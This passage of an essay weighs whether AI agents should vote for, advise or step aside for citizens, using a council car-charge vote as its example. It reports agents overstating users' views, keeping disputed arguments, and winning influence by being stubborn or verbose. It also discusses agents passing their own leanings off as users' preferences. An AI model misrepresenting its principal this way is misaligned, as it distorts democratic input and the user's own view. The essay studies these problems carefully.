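The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. It makes a big difference which. Suppose a share $e$ of an agent's opinions misrepresent its user, and she checks a share $c$ of them at random and fixes every mistake she finds. Among the opinions she leaves alone, the share that are wrong is

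$$\frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

If the agent is wrong 20% of the time and the person it speaks for checks one opinion in ten, about 18% of the opinions she leaves uncorrected are wrong, so her silence is almost no evidence that an opinion is right. If she checks nine in ten, the figure falls to about 2%. These figures are too low for an undecided person, because they assume that she recognises a mistake when she sees one.

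Low and Duys think people had little reason to check, since nothing important depended on the outcome. People might look more carefully at an agent that had a real vote on a car charge. That is plausible, but turnout in local elections suggests many people pay little attention to council decisions even when they are bound by them.

Users told the agent what was wrong with an opinion in only 12 cases. In nine of these, the user saved a new version, and in the other three the user gave up. About half of the corrections followed an email that pointed users to opinions the team had picked as likely to be wrong, so unprompted corrections would be rarer still.

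Users often complained that the agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The overstatement may come partly from the platform's instructions, which tell agents to open with a clear claim and avoid hedging. Other users wanted the agent to mention a second position alongside the first, and one asked for simpler language, complaining, "I don't even know what this is saying". In one abandoned case, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its new draft but kept its argument for a world government.

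A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, and so its future opinions, but it doesn't change the opinions the agent has already posted elsewhere. The user has to find and fix those one by one, which takes longer the more her agent has posted for her.

Habermolt also can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her. The resident would need a third option, "I had no view then, and I have one now". If the agent misread a user, it should correct the opinions it gave on her behalf as well as its memory. If she changed her mind, those opinions were accurate at the time and only need to be dated. But if the agent spoke for the resident before she had any view, it should withdraw what it said, because forming a view later doesn't mean she held one then.

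### Why people still want to be in the discussion

Low rates of correction would matter less if people were content to let an agent speak for them. In the budget experiment from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a single AI system and taking part directly. They closed 82% of the gap on a fairness questionnaire, which included items such as whether the process upheld ethical standards, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

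These percentages depend on the measure. Agents recovered only about 40% of the gap when measured by the short satisfaction ratings that participants gave during each process. Most people still preferred to take part themselves, but this meant joining a text chat with four AI agents rather than meeting other citizens. When the researchers asked people to compare sending an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly.

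People might still prefer to take part themselves even if their agents were better. The researchers found that whether people thought their agent was accurate explained virtually none of the gap in satisfaction. One participant felt that a short interview had left them with "no agency in the discussion", and another thought their agent had been "steamrolled". Others were glad of the help because they had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion.

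A process can also seem fair to everyone in it and still give some people more influence. In the study's simulated discussions, long-winded and stubborn agents gained more influence for their principals. In a version that used only Google's Gemini models, a group's final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to what a member wanted than the budgets of groups she wasn't in. Telling her agent to state her preferred percentages, rather than giving no figures, moved the budget another 2.5 points towards her. Changing the agent's instructions from very cooperative to very uncooperative moved it about 3 points towards her, and increasing the agent's messages from 5 words to 100 moved it about 3.4.

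An undecided person has no percentages to give her agent and little reason to tell it to be stubborn. Agents like these would therefore give extra weight to people who had already made up their minds, and nobody could detect this from a single discussion. About 80% of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but haven't tested this.

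### Should agents vote, advise or stay out?

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders expect agents to take on much more. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe an agent that learns a citizen's views and helps her decide how to vote. It asks her when it isn't confident of her position, but needn't if her past behaviour makes that clear. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, and people who rarely vote today, who are often poorer, might have more say. Schneier and Sanders consider agents casting the votes themselves far more speculative, and say it would take a great deal of trust.

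Their rule for when to ask works well for someone with settled views that the agent hasn't fully learnt, but less well for the resident. If nine in ten people with her job and her car say "no" when an interviewer mentions the cost, the agent may be 90% sure of her "no" and so not ring her.

Schneier and Sanders also suggest that the agent guess her position on new questions and check its guesses with her, so that both learn how often it needs to ask. With an undecided person, this could go wrong without either of them noticing. Suppose she has no view on ten council matters and accepts the agent's suggestion on eight because it sounds reasonable and she is busy. The agent records 80% accuracy and consults her less, although it has measured how readily she agrees with it.

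They acknowledge a version of this danger. They write that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and that citizens who start to believe an agent's account of what they want could lose their own convictions.

In their case against AI representatives, Lazar and Manuali set aside accuracy and ask what would be lost if the agents worked well. One of their objections is that existing designs extrapolate from a first survey and treat preferences as fixed, though they grant that a system could avoid this by going back to people several times. Habermolt allows such repeated consultation in principle, but its users' habits suggest that few people would bother.

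Their other objection, which applies however often the agent checks in, is that a person who sends an agent never has to face the people who disagree with her. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing a question from someone else's side, and changing one's mind because of it, is valuable in itself and as a way to reach better-considered opinions. They add that it helps people with opposed interests live together, and that arguments between real opponents bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. In the council's case, a night worker might mention at a meeting that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, a fact that no agent's memory contained.

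How much this counts against an agent depends on what the resident would have done without one. She loses a conversation if she would have spent the weekend talking to her neighbours, but not if she would have slept through the meeting and missed the vote. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that deliberation suffers mainly from people's unwillingness to spend time on it, and Low and Duys defend their platform as a way into discussions that would otherwise exclude most people. Nobody has yet measured how many people stop turning up once they have an agent, but researchers could find out by giving agents to a random half of a town.

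Revel and Pénigaud discuss AI systems that combine many people's opinions into a single judgement. They would let these systems inform public decisions but never make them, and they argue that there is no definite collective will for the systems to discover. They illustrate this with seven voters, here with the options renamed. Four residents rank no charge first, exemptions second and a charge on every car last. Two rank exemptions first, every car second and no charge last. One ranks every car first, exemptions second and no charge last. If only first choices count, no charge wins with four out of seven. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, exemptions win by nine points to eight. Both methods are defensible, and they disagree even though every voter here has a complete ranking, which the undecided resident lacks.

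A binding vote therefore gets its authority from a procedure that people understand and accept, not from finding the true answer. Everyone can see that each person has one vote and that the option with the most votes wins, but they can't see how a language model weighed their opinions. They therefore can't give informed consent to the model's result or confirm that it treated them equally. If they challenge the result, the model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, but it bears no responsibility for being wrong. Revel and Pénigaud also worry that people would feel unqualified to dispute a system they thought was smarter than they were.

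These arguments are strong against letting Habermolt's winning statement become law. They are weaker against a personal agent that fills in an ordinary ballot, because anyone can still check the count. People can't inspect how the agent chose the vote, and a voter who trusts her agent might say that this is her own business. But if one company's model fills in 70 of 100 ballots and leans the same way whenever its users have no view, even a transparent count will treat the model's leaning as those users' preferences.

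An advisory role also has a weakness, because advice can become binding in practice. A council that always adopts the agents' preferred option has handed over the decision, even if the agents' role is formally advisory. Revel and Pénigaud see the outputs as a compass that suggests directions, but this works only as long as officials sometimes choose differently and explain why.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that AI should make it easier for people to deliberate themselves, rather than substitute a machine's judgement for their choice. For the resident, that could mean a short voice conversation with two neighbours on her way to work. If she has ten minutes, this would suit her well because she has not yet formed a view.

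### A job description instead of a preference

The disagreement so far concerns what an agent should do with people's preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target. When a person's preferences change, or conflict from one situation to another, it is unclear what matching them would mean. They propose that a system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems would have different norms, just as we expect different things from a doctor and an estate agent.

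Lawyers show how this can work when one person acts for another. A lawyer may choose how to argue a case but normally needs the client's consent to settle it. This rule protects even a client who has no idea whether to settle, because it specifies only which decisions belong to the client, not what the client wants.

A voting agent could have similar rules. It might have to tell the resident about every vote it casts, separate what she said from what it inferred, avoid canvassing her while claiming to ask what she thinks, and get her explicit agreement before doing anything she can't undo. She could then hold the agent to account without having a view on the car charge. She could complain on Monday evening that it had voted without asking her, and a record of its calls and votes would settle whether that was true. It may take her a year to establish that it voted the wrong way.

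An agent could follow all of these rules of conduct and still not know how to vote, which is the hardest choice. Somebody also has to write the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to agree on them, but those people have conflicting interests. The resident might want an agent that argues hard for night workers, while her neighbours might prefer all agents to be brief and polite. If nobody organises a negotiation between them, the company that built the agent will set the rules.

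### Cast the vote, abstain or ask

On Monday morning, a few hours before the vote, the agent has the "no" from Friday and some notes about a night shift and a child with asthma.

The agent should try to ask her, which nearly everyone in this dispute could accept. Schneier and Sanders would want it to ask because it is unsure, or ought to be. Lazar and Manuali would rather she heard from her neighbours than from software, so the agent could tell her when the residents' meeting starts and offer to summarise the papers. Under the role norms above, it would have to make clear that she is free to have no view. If she answers and forms a view, she can vote herself or tell the agent how to vote.

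If she doesn't answer, the agent could cast a vote based on its forecast. The best argument for this is that people who work nights are the hardest to reach, so an agent that abstains whenever it gets no reply will silence them more often than it silences people with office jobs. But the forecast is least reliable for someone in her position, evidence from Habermolt suggests it may contain more of the model's opinion than hers, and she can't take the vote back.

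The city might try to solve this by making votes provisional, counting each agent's vote unless the person objected within a fortnight. If people objected as rarely as Habermolt's users revised their opinions, almost all of these predicted votes would stand, and the city would be treating silence as consent. If it instead counted only the votes that people confirmed, it would disproportionately discard the votes of people who are hardest to reach.

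When a woman has given the agent voting for her no instructions, abstaining is the better default because it doesn't attribute to her a choice she never made. She can change that default beforehand. If she told the agent in January to follow her son's doctor on questions of air quality, it has a mandate to do so, and it should tell her afterwards what the doctor advised and how it voted. If she has said only that she couldn't afford to pay every night, a ranked ballot would let the agent put the option of a charge on every car in last place and rank the other two equally. If the ballot allows only one choice, her statement doesn't give the agent enough information to choose between those two.

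The agent can also abstain more usefully than a person who stays at home. With her permission, it could report that its principal has no view yet, that it couldn't reach her, and that she works nights. The council could publish the number of such reports next to the result without counting them as votes, the kind of use Revel and Pénigaud recommend. If the charge on every car passed by 20 votes and 150 agents had filed that report, the council would have good reason to delay the charge and hold a meeting when night workers could come.
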